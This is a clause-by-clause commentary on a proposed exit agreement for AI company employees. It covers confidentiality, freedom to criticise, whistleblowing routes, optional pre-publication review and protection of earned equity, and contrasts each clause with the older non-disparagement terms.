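> You will not disclose secret information you learned through your work if doing so would expose a weakness in the Company's security, reveal someone's private data or help a competitor copy the Company's technology. Examples are unpublished training methods, training times and chip counts. This duty lasts as long as the information stays secret.

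The old clause restricted negative remarks. The new one restricts only remarks that reveal confidential information, such as a training method, whether they are praise or insults. The examples help people who would not realize that a number can be confidential. The duty of confidentiality has no fixed end date, but it ends for each fact once that fact is public.

> For two years after you leave, you will not quote colleagues' private messages or name the people who wrote them. You may say what the Company decided.

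This protects frank discussion while it is recent. The researcher could report that managers overruled the testing team in March, but could not publish the emails.

> You may criticise the Company, its leaders and its products, in public or in private. You may show this agreement to anyone.

Deleting the ban on criticism would have the same legal effect as expressly permitting it, but a worried employee should not have to infer that permission from a missing sentence. Defamation law would still apply.

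> You may report a suspected crime or a danger to the public to any government authority without telling the Company. You may also report a serious danger to [the independent organisation]. If it does not confirm within 30 days that the Company is dealing with the danger, you may warn the public. You may not reveal trade secrets, or more than people need to know. The two-year limit on quoting and naming colleagues does not apply to these reports and warnings.

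Statutes already protect some reports to officials, but employees are more likely to read their contract than the statutes. The independent organisation decides whether the company has responded properly, so neither side judges its own case. The ban on revealing trade secrets is stricter than the letter's final request, but a company would be unlikely to sign without that ban.

> You may ask [the neutral reviewer] to check a draft, but you do not have to, and the Company will not hold it against you if you don't. If the reviewer clears the draft and the Company does not go to court within five days, the Company will not act against you for publishing it. If the reviewer takes more than 14 days, the Company will not claim money from you over that draft.

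The old clause left the author to guess. Stating that review is optional matters because a company might otherwise tell a judge that the author recklessly refused a free check.

> If you break this agreement, the Company may ask a court to stop the disclosure and to award damages for any loss the Company can prove. The Company will not cancel equity you have earned or stop you from selling it on the same terms as current employees.

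The company can still seek remedies for real harm, but it can no longer threaten people's savings. The promise about sales also prevents it from excluding people from tender offers, which was OpenAI's other threat.

> This agreement replaces every earlier promise you made not to criticise the Company.

Without that sentence, a researcher could sign the new exit papers and still be bound for life by a ban in the contract they accepted when they joined.
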